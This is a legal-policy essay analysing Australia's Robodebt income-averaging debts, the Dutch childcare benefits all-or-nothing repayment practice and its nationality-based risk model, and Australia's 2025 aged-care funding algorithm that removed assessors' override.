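The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink. Under the Social Security Act 1991, the size of many benefits depends on the recipient's income in each fortnight, so someone with irregular work may be entitled to the full amount in one fortnight and nothing in the next. Recipients had to report their income to Centrelink every fortnight. The Australian Taxation Office held employers' reports of what they had paid each worker over a whole financial year, or over the part of it that the job lasted.

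Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, a class action led by a former recipient named Katherine Prygodicz, described how the scheme combined the two sets of records:

1. Software compared the tax office's figures with the income the person had reported to Centrelink.
2. If they differed, the Department wrote to the person and asked them to confirm or update their income by a set date. It warned that it would otherwise rely on the tax office's figures.
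3. If the person did not reply, or did not send enough to explain the difference, the software divided the tax office's total evenly between the fortnights of the job. This is income averaging. The averaged amounts replaced the ones the person had reported.
4. The software recalculated the benefit for each fortnight. If the person had received more than the new figure, the Department sent a notice claiming the difference as a debt.
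5. If the person did not pay, the Department could take the money from their tax refund or bank account, or sue.

People often struggled to find payslips and bank statements for the second step, because the Department was sometimes asking about work they had done several years earlier.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but not for someone whose earnings vary. Suppose Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight in a shop for 13 fortnights, $26,000 in total. She then leaves to study and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on a benefit, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her employer gives the tax office one total for the year. Averaging divides $26,000 by 26 and assigns $1,000 to every fortnight, including those in which Mia earned nothing.

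Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Someone with an income of $1,000 would be entitled to only $100, so the Department calculates that it overpaid Mia by $400 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefit. It sends her a bill for $5,200, although she received exactly what the law allowed.

Mia's situation is not unusual. Students are especially likely to have uneven earnings because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as Peter Whiteford pointed out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote a report on averaging for the later royal commission, had warned about the problem in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that "they can't possibly have done that".

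### Deanna Amato's $1.48

Deanna Amato worked in a café and began a full-time course in February 2012. Between April and June that year she received Austudy, a benefit for students aged 25 or older. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), from her case against the Commonwealth, gives an unusually detailed account of how officials raised a debt.

In August 2017, the Department learned from the tax office that the café had paid Amato $24,811 in the 2011–12 financial year. It wrote to an address she had left almost three years earlier, and the post office returned one of the letters. She was no longer on benefits, so she had no duty to tell Centrelink that she had moved. On the morning of 27 February 2018, a compliance officer ran a provisional calculation, phoned Amato three minutes later and left a message. An officer left another message the next day and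 applied the averaged data within the hour.

Dividing $24,811 by 366 days gave $67.79 a day, or $949.05 a fortnight, and this figure replaced everything Amato had reported. The resulting debt was $2,924.28. This was about $42 more than all the Austudy she had received, because the Department had included a fortnight for which it had paid her nothing. The Department also added a penalty of $291.10, and in September 2018 it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87.

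Amato found out about the debt from her accountant in January 2019. When she telephoned Centrelink, an officer checked it and removed the extra fortnight but kept the averaging. The Department did not use its legal power to demand records from her employer and bank until after she sued in June. The employer answered within a week. The records showed that Amato had received $1.48 too much in one fortnight and about $487 too little across two others.

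### No evidence of a debt

Under section 1222A of the Social Security Act, a benefit payment becomes a debt "if, and only if" a legal provision makes it one. The relevant provision was section 1223(1), which says that a payment someone was not entitled to receive "is a debt due to the Commonwealth". Section 1229 then requires the head of the Department to send a notice. Officials have no choice between lawful outcomes at any of these points, because whether a debt exists depends only on whether the person received too much.

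In *Hangan*, a 1982 case about an earlier version of the law, the head of the social security department argued that debts arose automatically, leaving no decision for a tribunal to review. The court rejected this, holding that an official has to determine that the conditions for a debt exist before trying to recover it. Victoria Legal Aid's *Written Submissions of the Applicant* (2019), filed for Amato, built on that case. It argued that a yearly average was no evidence of what she had earned in a particular fortnight, and neither was her failure to answer letters. By treating her silence as confirmation, it argued, the Department was making her disprove a debt it had never established.

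The Commonwealth conceded before the hearing. On 27 November 2019, Justice Davies made orders that both sides had agreed to. A news report reposted by the AI Incident Database quotes the key wording: there was "no probative material" to show that the average matched Amato's actual income, so the conclusion that she had received too much was "not open on the material before the decision-maker".

In 2021, Murphy made similar declarations for the whole class. A decision that someone owed a debt was invalid if it met all of the following conditions:

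- the person's benefit depended on their fortnightly income;
- officials assumed that the person had earned more in a fortnight than they had reported;
- the assumption came from averaging the tax office's figures over a longer period;
- officials relied solely on those figures, with no evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant amount and nothing else to support the assumption.

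The declarations therefore do not rule out all averaging. If an employer had confirmed that Mia earned the same wage all year, an officer could have used the average. Nor do the declarations establish that everyone who received a Robodebt notice had been paid correctly. The Commonwealth argued that some members of the class had been overpaid, and that it could keep their money even though it had calculated the debts unlawfully. The parties settled on the first day of the trial, so no judge ruled on that argument.

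No court has decided the legality of averaging after full argument, because both cases ended by agreement. The concession still looks correct. As Victoria Legal Aid pointed out, the Act allows officials to spread certain kinds of income over longer periods. For example, they may treat some lump sums as arriving in 52 weekly parts, but that provision excludes income from work. An Act that permits averaging so selectively is hard to read as giving a general power to average wages. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider benefit decisions on their merits, had also rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. Murphy criticised the Commonwealth for neither following those rulings nor appealing against them.

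The government set up a royal commission in August 2022, and it reported in July 2023. In the preface to its report, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". She also found that officials had colluded to hide the scheme's "lack of legal foundation" (quoted in Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*).

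The commission traced the problem to before the scheme began, in an account that Justice Beach (2026) quoted at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that the Act relied on actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the plan would need legislation. By early March they had drafted a proposal for Cabinet in which they did not mention averaging, denied that legislation was necessary and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would not change.

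The lawyers' advice also shows how the government could have averaged incomes lawfully. If Parliament had passed an Act requiring officials to average wages, averaging would have been a legislative rule. Officials would have had to apply it, even though it would have been just as unfair to Mia.

### The penalty fee

Section 1228B gives officials no choice about the 10 per cent penalty once certain facts exist, so the statute does not support describing the penalty as a discretion that the Department turned into an automatic charge. The penalty "is added" to a debt that arose because the person "refused or failed to provide information" about their earnings when social security law required it, or "knowingly or recklessly" gave false or misleading information. Officials must still judge how the person behaved, and applying the part about false information comes close to accusing the person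 of fraud.

The Department replaced that judgement with a simpler rule. In its Operational Blueprint, the manual for compliance officers, it told them to add a "recovery fee" if the person had not provided information about the income under review. Amato had not provided any because the letters had gone to her old address. Victoria Legal Aid also argued that the letters were not formal notices under the Act, so nobody had a legal duty to answer them. The Commonwealth defended the penalty by arguing that, on the information officers had, Amato had knowingly or recklessly misreported her income, not that she had failed to reply. It dropped this argument in November 2019 and, according to Victoria Legal Aid, conceded that the penalty was unlawful.

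Officials applied a test that differed from the one in the Act, as had happened with the February date for school leavers in *Green v Daniels*. Allowing exceptions would not have made the test lawful.

### Waiver, write-off and tax refunds

The Act gives officials discretion over whether to forgive a debt. Under section 1237AAD, they may waive all or part of it if there are "special circumstances (other than financial hardship alone)" that make this desirable. They must also be satisfied that nobody knowingly caused the debt by making a false statement or breaking the rules, and that a waiver is more appropriate than a write-off. A write-off stops recovery without cancelling the debt, and section 1236 allows it only on listed grounds, such as that the person cannot afford to repay. By contrast, section 1237AAA requires officials to waive debts that are too small to be worth collecting. The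 Department used that section to waive Amato's debt of $1.48.

The procedure that the Australian Government Solicitor described included no step for an officer to consider special circumstances or ability to pay before the Department sent a debt notice or took a tax refund. The process for taking refunds was largely automatic. The Department looked for people who had left the benefit system, owed at least $20 and had no repayment arrangement. When one of them was due a refund, the tax office's system alerted the Department's system, which sent back the amount to deduct.

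Under section 1230C, the Department could take a person's refund only if it had first tried another method of recovery and could show that the person had failed to agree to, or keep to, a reasonable repayment plan. Amato's lawyers argued that a person who does not know about a debt cannot fail to agree to a plan for repaying it. The Commonwealth conceded that taking her refund was unlawful, but on the simpler ground that it had no legal basis for taking it.

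None of this proves that officials fettered the power to waive debts. An official who has not considered a waiver that nobody requested has not necessarily closed their mind to one, and the Department's notices told people they could ask for a review. Neither Amato nor the class based a claim on the waiver power, so the courts did not consider how officials had used it. In practice, the power was of little use to someone in Amato's position, because she could not request a waiver before she knew about the debt. A waiver was also the wrong remedy, because someone who has been paid correctly needs the Department to withdraw its claim, not to excuse them from paying.

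### What the officers were allowed to consider

Murphy describes a system that treated the averaged amounts as people's actual earnings and sent out the debt notices. The papers in Amato's case show more human involvement, at least in the version of the scheme that began in February 2017. Before raising Amato's debt, a compliance officer checked her payment history and any earnings that the Department had already verified. The Blueprint also required officers to look for past debts and requests to employers.

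These checks left little room for judgement. The Blueprint told officers not to rely on the income a person had reported at the time unless someone had verified it, but allowed them to rely on averaged tax data. It did not tell them to ask the employer for records before raising a debt. If two telephone calls produced no explanation, officers had to treat the average as accurate enough to support a debt. The officer handling Amato's file gave the reason as "Because customer failed to answer both attempts, match data will be applied".

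An officer who wrote that note had probably done enough thinking to satisfy the *Pintarich* majority, so the Department could not have made the scheme lawful just by putting a person at the end of the process. The officer needed evidence of what Amato had earned in each fortnight, or the authority to look for it.

### The argument that Robodebt was fettering

There is a reasonable case for calling the whole scheme a fetter. The law required officers to determine whether each person had been overpaid. These instructions told them in advance which evidence to disregard and what to conclude if nobody answered the telephone. Amato's own reports were on file, but no officer could give them any weight. If discretion includes every judgement an official has to make, including judgements about facts, then the Department's policy prevented officers from exercising it here.

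Calling this fettering uses the word loosely, and Amato's lawyers did not rely on that description. They argued that the Blueprint directed officers away from the question in section 1223, whether she had received money she was not entitled to. They called this an error of law and cited *Green v Daniels*. Their description is better because the officers had no discretion to fetter. If Amato had received the right amount, nobody could lawfully choose to bill her.

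The scheme might have met the low standard of openness in *British Oxygen*. The Department wrote to people, asked for an explanation and recalculated if they sent in payslips. Of the roughly 648,000 members of the class action, about 202,000 had debts that did not ultimately rest on averaging. Officials had mostly calculated those debts from payslips, bank statements and other information that people had supplied. Many people who responded could change the basis of the calculation, so the policy was not closed to new information. But the Department had no right to put people to the work of supplying that information.

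Whether the fault is called fettering also affects the remedy. Letting senior officers make exceptions for people who were ill or had moved house might have cured a fetter, but the Department would have kept sending invalid notices to everyone who did not ask for an exception. In November 2019 the Department addressed the main fault by announcing that it would no longer raise debts by averaging alone.

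The objection to the fettering label has limits, because waiver, write-off and the choice of how to recover money did involve discretion. Officials could have fettered that discretion even for people whose debts were valid. An agency that replaced averaging with accurate payroll data would still need someone who could consider a request for a waiver. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal raises a further problem, since officials there read the statute itself as leaving them no choice.

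### Refunds and settlements

The unlawful debts totalled at least $1.763 billion, of which the Commonwealth had collected about $751 million from some 381,000 people. In May 2020, the minister responsible announced that the Commonwealth would refund everything it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It also cancelled the unpaid debts.

By the time Murphy approved a settlement of the class action in June 2021, the Commonwealth had refunded $707.9 million. It agreed to pay another $112 million, including legal costs, mainly to compensate people for the time they had spent without their money. Murphy called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in public administration, but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known it was unlawful. He wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

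The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the class's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024, two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied for permission to appeal against the settlement out of time so that they could add a claim for misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that an official acted beyond their powers, that they knew this or were recklessly indifferent to it, and that they intended or foresaw harm or were recklessly indifferent to the risk of it. An official can fetter a discretion or raise a debt without evidence without having any such state of mind.

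The appeal never reached a hearing. After mediation in July 2025, the Commonwealth agreed to pay up to $548.5 million on top of the earlier $112 million. Of the new sum, up to $475 million was for compensation, $60 million for administration and $13.5 million for legal costs. Beach approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. With both sides' consent, he set aside the orders that had approved the 2021 settlement but left Murphy's declarations about invalid debts in place. No court has found that an official committed misfeasance, because that claim never went to trial. The New Daily (2026) put the total cost of Robodebt to the government at more than $2.4 billion.

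SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for compensation by the time of the approval. Beach explained that people can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any loss if their debts were based wholly on averaging and they had paid some or all of the money. The same applies to people whose recalculated debt was smaller than the amount the Commonwealth had taken. Others who received an averaged debt can claim $1,000 if they show that it harmed them. Anyone in these groups can ask for an individual assessment instead, with up to $50,000 available for psychiatric injury.

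The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed materially to the death. Administrators expect to make the last payments by the end of July 2028. People who answered a Robodebt letter with their own income records will receive nothing if officials then calculated their debts from those records.

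## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, Dutch parents who could not prove a small part of their childcare costs had to repay a whole year's childcare benefit. Officials believed two statutes required this, and the country's highest court for benefit disputes agreed until October 2019, when it held that the same statutes gave officials a choice. In Robodebt, by contrast, the main fault was a lack of evidence.

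The Dutch scandal also involved an algorithm that used nationality to help select parents for checks. The algorithm was unlawful, but it did not determine how much anyone had to repay.

### Advances and settlement

The Childcare Act, which came into force on 1 January 2005, was meant to help parents work by paying part of their childcare costs. The benefits office of the Dutch tax authority runs the scheme. The General Act on Income-Related Schemes (Awir) governs how the office pays and recovers this and other benefits. A parent who disagrees with a decision can object to the office, then go to a district court, and then appeal to the judicial division of the Council of State (Raad van State). The division's judges later examined their own part in the scandal in the Council's *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* ("Lessons from the childcare benefit cases", 2021).

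The amount of the benefit depends on the parents' income, the hours of care and the hourly price, up to a legal maximum. The office pays a monthly advance during the year and settles the final amount afterwards. Parents must pay part of the cost themselves. This "own contribution", as the Dutch call it, averaged 27 per cent of eligible costs in 2019. At settlement, parents may have to show what they actually paid.

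From 2005 to 2009 the office mostly paid out advances and did little checking. It then began to check systematically, and asked parents about payments from several years before. Until 2012 it usually paid the advances to parents, who passed the money on to a childminder. Many parents had kept no records, and some had given their government login details to people who then applied for benefits in their names. Parents could face repayment claims for several years at once, and the Raad van State reports that these could reach tens of thousands of euros.

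### What a missing €500 could cost

The figures in this example are invented. Sanne's childminder charges €10,000 for the year. At Sanne's income, the benefit covers 80 per cent of the cost, so she receives €8,000 in advances and must pay the other €2,000 herself. After the year ends, she can prove that she paid the childminder €9,500, but she has no record of the last €500.

Under the "all or nothing" practice used before October 2019, the office would have decided that Sanne was entitled to nothing and asked her to repay the full €8,000, which she had already spent on childcare.

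On a proportional calculation, Sanne is entitled to 80 per cent of the €9,500 she can prove, which is €7,600. She has to repay €400. If there are special circumstances, the office must also consider whether to reclaim less.

### How the office and the court found a duty

The office reached the €8,000 in two legal steps. It determined Sanne's entitlement under the Childcare Act, then recovered the difference under the Awir. The practice depended on a strict reading of both statutes.

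Under Article 1.7 of the Childcare Act, the amount of the benefit depends on the parents' means and the cost of childcare, which in turn depends on the hours and the price. Article 18 of the Awir requires parents to supply information. The office inferred from these two articles that a parent who had not paid the whole year's costs was entitled to nothing. Neither article contains that rule, and the Raad van State now accepts that the Childcare Act did not specify what should happen when a parent failed to account for all the money.

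Article 26 of the Awir stated more explicitly that if revising an advance left an amount to reclaim, the recipient owed that amount "in its entirety". In a 2008 case about housing benefit, the Council of State held that this rule was mandatory and that nothing in the Awir allowed the office to waive recovery. So once the office set the entitlement at nil, the recipient owed the whole advance.

A working group of the Raad van State has traced how the court came to accept the first step. In the earliest cases, in 2011 and 2012, parents had proved no payments or almost none. One family could account for about €1,600 out of €60,000. Refusing the benefit in such cases is easy to defend, because a benefit can only contribute towards costs that exist.

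On 19 December 2012 the court decided the case of a father who owed his childminder €9,275 and could prove he had paid €7,276. He argued that he should at least receive benefit on the amount he had paid. The court upheld the decision to give him nothing, without responding to that argument. It relied on its earlier rulings, which contained no reasoning about partial payment, and so extended a rule for parents who had proved nothing to parents who had proved most of their costs.

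The court gave a justification on 2 April 2014. A mother had paid part of her 2009 childcare costs in 2011, which was too late to count, and had not told the office that she had agreed to pay late. The Childcare Act requires a written contract between the parent and the childcare provider. The court reasoned that because the costs she had paid on time did not match her contract, the care had not taken place under the kind of contract the Act required, so she was entitled to nothing. This argument is strained, because people who fall behind on a bill still owe the money under their contract.

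Before that ruling, some of the court's own members and lawyers had doubts, pointing out that a taxpayer who claims too large a deduction does not lose the whole refund. Others replied that refusing an entire subsidy is not unusual when the recipient has not met its conditions. The office mainly argued that parents would risk nothing by overstating their costs if they lost only the excess, since it could check only a limited number of claims. That is a good reason for some penalty, but it does not explain why the penalty should equal the whole benefit. Because the benefit depends on income, this penalty also fell hardest on families who qualified for the most help.

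A ruling of 8 June 2016 concerned a father who could not prove €296 of his €9,589 in costs. The office had a practice of ignoring small shortfalls, which it called rounding differences, and he argued that his was only 3.09 per cent of the total. The court instead calculated the €296 as a share of his own contribution, which was 23.21 per cent, and held that this was too large to ignore.

He also argued that the result was disproportionate. Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act requires Dutch officials to weigh the interests a decision affects, and the decision's harmful consequences must not be disproportionate to its aims. But officials cannot do this weighing where legislation leaves no room for it. The court held that article 1.7 and article 26 left no room, so the office could not consider the costs he had provably paid.

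The district court in Rotterdam read the law differently. For a time it awarded benefit in proportion to what parents had paid, and it wrote to the Council of State to explain its approach. The Council's judges discussed the letter but never answered it. Between July 2014 and March 2017 they allowed nineteen appeals by the benefits office against Rotterdam rulings, and the district court eventually adopted the Council's interpretation.

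### The rulings of 23 October 2019

The Council of State changed its mind about both steps on the same day, in two separate cases.

In the first case, a mother could not prove €2,174 of her €15,769 in costs for 2014 and about half of her costs for 2015. The court now read article 1.7 as allowing the office to award benefit on costs that a parent had only partly paid. Because the office had this discretion, article 3:4 required it to weigh the mother's interests and avoid a disproportionate result.

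In the second case, the office wanted a mother of five on a minimum income to repay €34,566 in advances for 2010. Two people at a childminding agency had applied in her name and received the money in the agency's bank account. A criminal court had convicted them of offences connected with false benefit applications, including hers. The mother said that hardly any of the childcare had taken place. The full ruling appears in Drahmann and Jongkind (2020), a commentary by two Leiden legal scholars.

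A proportional calculation would not have helped the mother, because she accepted that she was entitled to nothing for that year. She needed the office to have a choice at the second step. The court found that the office had discretion over how much to recover, because Article 26 required her to pay but did not require the office to collect the full amount. It held that reclaiming all of it from a victim of the fraud was disproportionate. The office could not pursue the two fraudsters for the money, because the provision that might have allowed this did not cover benefit years before 2014, but the court held that it could not simply pass the whole loss on to the mother.

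The judges gave the office 26 weeks to decide again and did not set a new amount in either case. They left the office to determine how to treat parents whose cases had already ended.

The wording of the statutes had not changed. The court explained its new reading by pointing to the financial harm it had seen in many similar cases, and to reports by the National Ombudsman and a government advisory council on how debt affects families. These are reasons to want a different reading, but they are not evidence of what the words mean. Drahmann and Jongkind welcomed the outcome but were surprised by it, because they thought full repayment was the most logical reading of article 26.

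The new reading of the Childcare Act is easier to defend. When a benefit depends on costs, lower costs naturally lead to a smaller benefit, and the Act's text contained no rule that partial payment earns nothing. Most scholars who later wrote about the issue thought the old approach was wrong, but the Raad van State notes that more of them supported the strict reading of article 26 than the strict reading of the Childcare Act. It is therefore fair to say that the court misread the Childcare Act, but whether it misread article 26 is more open to dispute.

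The change also had limits. In December 2019 the court applied its new approach to another mother and found that her circumstances were not special enough to require the office to reclaim less. On 30 September 2020 it ruled on a different condition for the benefit, in article 1.6(3) of the Childcare Act, and held that this article left no room for exceptions (discussed in Drahmann and Jongkind, 2021).

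### Why the court took so long

Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired the court's judicial division, wrote in a Dutch law journal that the division had stayed in a "strict groove" for too long. In the 2021 review, the judges apologised for failing to give parents the legal protection they were entitled to expect, and concluded that they could and should have changed course earlier.

They gave several explanations, which they said were not excuses. One was that after they first held that the statutes were mandatory, arguments about proportionality could not succeed, however harsh the result. Another was that they had valued consistency so highly that some judges and lawyers found it difficult to raise doubts about the outcome of individual cases.

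Politics also played a part. In 2013 the Netherlands learned of benefit fraud by Bulgarian gangs, and members of parliament repeatedly pressed ministers to be stricter. Parliament had earlier rejected amendments to add a hardship clause to the Awir, which would have let officials depart from its rules in unfair cases. When the government proposed the Awir, the Council of State's own advisory division had warned that a scheme processing so many benefits needed such a clause. The judges treated its absence as a sign that the legislature wanted no exceptions. This was a reasonable inference about article 26 but a weak one about article 1.7, because the court still had to establish that the Childcare Act contained the rule in question.

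The judges also knew little about how the office collected debts, partly because disputes over collection went to the civil courts. The office's representatives told the judges that parents could pay what they could afford for 24 months, after which the office would not pursue the rest, unless the parent had acted intentionally or with gross negligence. In practice, the office did not count some of a family's other debts when it calculated what the family could afford.

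The court made the outcome less harsh in some cases without reconsidering the rule. From 2015, about a hundred cases ended in settlements, some of which included a more favourable decision from the office. Many of the settlements may only have resolved disagreements about evidence, which requires no discretion. But the judges acknowledged that settling the hard cases had kept them from reaching a more general solution. The settlements also meant that other parents and the district courts did not hear about the results.

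A parliamentary committee had already criticised the court in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), for not using general principles of good administration to set the statute aside. Under established Dutch doctrine, courts may refuse to apply a regulation made by ministers or councils if the result would be disproportionate, but they may not do this with a mandatory rule in an act of parliament. The court avoided the problem in 2019 by deciding that the acts were not mandatory on these points.

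The scandal brought down the government of Prime Minister Mark Rutte (Verfassungsblog, 2021). The speaker of the Dutch lower house then asked the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, why the checks on government power had worked so poorly. The Venice Commission (2021) called the failures "serious and systemic" and said they involved all branches of government. It also thought the country's rule-of-law mechanisms had eventually worked. That is true of the institutions, but it was of little benefit at the time to parents who had lost their cases years earlier.

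### The risk-classification model

The benefits office used a risk-classification model to help choose which applications its staff would check. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found that an indicator in this model had used applicants' nationality without a lawful basis from at least March 2016 to October 2018. It also found that the office had unlawfully kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities until 30 June 2020. It fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for these and other violations.

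Aleid Wolfsen, chairman of the Dutch data protection authority, said that unlawful processing with an algorithm had violated the right to non-discrimination (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The junior finance minister told parliament that the government had accepted the data protection authority's conclusions when its investigation ended in July 2020 (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021).

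These findings are about data protection and discrimination. The authority did not fine the minister for reclaiming too much money, and the Council of State did not consider the model when it ended the all-or-nothing practice. Parents did not know about the selection method, so they could hardly have complained about it. According to the Council of State, they had not raised risk profiles in their appeals, and the use of nationality had not come to light there.

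### Which harms came from software

The model affected who was selected for a check, but selection did not itself create a debt. An official still had to ask for proof, find that some was missing, and apply the rule that parents who had paid only part of their childcare costs were entitled to no benefit. That rule determined how much they had to repay.

If the model had selected Sanne because of her nationality but the office had calculated her benefit proportionally, she would have suffered discrimination and lost €400. If the office had selected her by lottery and kept the all-or-nothing practice, she would have lost €8,000 without any discrimination. The two faults together were worse than either alone, because biased selection exposed some groups to a ruinous practice more often. But correcting the model would have left that practice in place for everyone the office checked.

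The dates also show that the rule did not depend on the nationality indicator. In 2012, the Council of State upheld a nil award to a parent who had paid most of his costs. The earliest use of nationality in the model that the data protection authority established was more than three years later. Officials and judges had derived the rule from statutes and could have applied it in the same way to paper files.

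In one group of cases, software other than the risk model seems to have contributed to the debts. In 2014 a fraud team investigated parents who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven, and the office stopped the benefits of about 232 families while it checked them. Under the Awir's procedure for suspending payments, the office needed a concrete reason for suspicion and had to notify the parent in writing, and the parent could object.

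The office did not use this procedure. For one mother, it revised her advance for September to December 2014 to nil under a different article. It later told the Council of State that it did this for "system-technical reasons" and that the effect was the same. But the effect on the mother was different, because the decision she received made the end of her payments so inconspicuous that she could not have been expected to realise she needed to object.

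Her child stayed in childcare after the payments stopped, and she did not pay the full costs for the last four months of 2014. The office concluded that she had not paid the whole year's costs. Under the all-or-nothing practice, it cancelled her entitlement for all of 2014, including the eight months before it stopped paying.

On 8 March 2017 the court held that the office had acted carelessly and bypassed the legal protections for suspending payments. It allowed an exception to the rule about paying the whole year's costs, so the office had to consider the periods before and after the stop separately. The working group of the Raad van State describes this as a partial retreat from the all-or-nothing practice, two and a half years before the court abandoned it. The office's computer system may have made the lawful procedure inconvenient, but officials chose another and defended it in court.

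### How a misreading removes a discretion

The benefits office believed that it had no discretion, so it did not fetter it in the usual way. A common-law court would probably call that belief an error of law. The practical result for the parents was much the same as for the Windrush applicant in *Hippolyte*.

The rule against fettering offers little protection against this kind of error, because a court that shares the agency's misreading will find no discretion to protect. A chance to be heard does not help either. The father who was missing €296 put his case to the office, a district court and the Council of State. All three could listen carefully and still tell him that the law left no choice.

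Software based on such a reading would repeat the error in every file. A programmer who asked the benefits office for its rules in 2016 could have programmed it to set the entitlement to zero whenever proven costs fell short of the costs owed by more than a rounding difference. A tester would have found that the output matched officials' decisions, and a lawyer could have cited years of rulings in support. An override would have made little difference, because officials would have thought it unlawful to use one for a parent like Sanne.

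After the 2019 rulings, the agency could have such a program replace the nil award with a proportional calculation, which is simple arithmetic. The discretion under article 26 is harder to program because it depends on special circumstances that no one can list in advance. In the case of the mother of five, someone would have had to find out that the people who received her benefit had criminal convictions for it, and then decide how that affected her case.

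### Redress and reform

On 20 December 2019 the finance ministry issued the *Verzamelbesluit Toeslagen* (Staatscourant, 2019), a decree in the official gazette that sets out how the office calculates benefit when a parent has paid only part of the costs. After the rulings and an advisory committee's interim report in November 2019, the ministry also set up a redress operation for affected parents, which was still under way when the judges published their review two years later.

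Parliament then amended the Awir. A new article 13b requires the office to weigh the interests involved and avoid disproportionate consequences, in almost the same words as article 3:4 of the general statute. Article 49 adds a hardship provision for childcare benefit. The government said article 13b was meant to put the court's 2019 holding beyond doubt. It is a firmer basis for the discretion than the court's interpretation of article 26, because the office can no longer argue that the Awir rules out proportionality. In a study completed in October 2025, Groen, Huisman and Jak still treat the two 2019 rulings as a turning point in Dutch administrative law.

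Supervision of automated selection has taken longer. In August 2025 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the tax authority for a plan to test its automated selection tools (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). The tests were to cover compliance with article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The tax authority submitted its plan on the 1 December deadline. The regulator sent its assessment (*Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak*, 2026) on 23 February 2026, more than seven years after the benefits office had stopped using nationality in its risk model.

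## Australia's aged-care assessment algorithm

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government-funded help many older Australians can get at home. The officials who make the formal decisions may not choose a different amount, and their department says the law leaves them no choice. Dutch officials took the same view of childcare benefit for years before a court rejected it. The Australian department has a stronger case because it can point to a legislative rule, but the rule omits part of the calculation.

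### From interview to funding level

The algorithm is part of Support at Home, a national programme meant to help people stay in their own homes instead of moving into residential care. An assessor interviews the applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels, direct them to a more basic programme, or find them ineligible. A second algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. An official called an assessment delegate then makes the formal decision.

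Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 A$78,106, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A difference of one level can be worth A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs the programme, says the funding algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well they are already getting the help they need. The third covers "compounding factors", which make someone's situation more complex than that of other people with similar abilities and support.

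One family complained to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates how federal agencies treat the public, after the system gave their mother a wait of ten to eleven months. The French site SocialMag reported that she had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. Her wait depended on her priority category, not her funding level, but assessors cannot change either.

About 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment by April 2026, which is few compared with the more than 200,000 assessments the Department says took place in 2024–25. However, the Nationals, an opposition party, claim in *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that review requests rose almost sixfold in a year. Neither figure shows how often the algorithm gets the level wrong. Some people who ask for a review will have received the right level, and others will not ask because they do not know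 how the tool scored them.

### How assessors lost the override

In April 2023 the Department began a three-month pilot of the questionnaire, which produced 22,002 assessments. The Department asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. The firm's report is in *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law.

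Taylor Fry understood that the Department would test the model further before deciding how far a person should keep the final say over funding. The firm assessed whether the data were good enough to build a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments rather than replace them. It did not examine whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and thought it prudent to run the system for a period before letting it affect anyone's funding. The pilot is therefore reasonable evidence that the questionnaire could collect useful data, but not that delegates could do without an override.

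The government seems to have decided early to remove the override. A Senate inquiry heard that it made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 Budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. That Budget came out in May 2024, about six months before Parliament passed the Aged Care Act 2024 and more than a year before the detailed rules under it.

In October 2025, officials at the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing prepared an updated assessment manual and talking points for calls to the organisations that employ the assessors. According to these documents, an assessor could still override the tool to recommend short-term help, such as end-of-life care, or a place in residential care, but not to move someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. There was no exception for First Nations people, although assessors were to consider using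 culturally appropriate questionnaires.

Officials called the change a clarification, but one question they expected from assessors began "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". They did not dispute that description in their answer. They said that assessors still used clinical judgement when filling in the questionnaire.

The software let assessors change a level but prompted them for a reason. The Department planned to monitor these changes and, as part of managing the organisations' contracts, to raise with them any that broke the guidance. Assessors were therefore constrained by an instruction rather than a software limit, and whether that instruction was lawful depends on the underlying legislation.

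### Law or manual?

Section 78 of the Aged Care Act 2024 governs the decision about a person's level. In an email of 14 October 2025, a senior official summarised it as requiring decisions "in accordance with criteria, methods or procedures prescribed by the rules". These are the Aged Care Rules 2025, which are legislative rules, not policy. Section 81-10 of the Rules contains the criteria for ongoing home support. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organisations that these criteria were "prescriptive" and did not allow a delegate to approve an ongoing level different from the tool's outcome. It said it had "clear legal guidance" to this effect.

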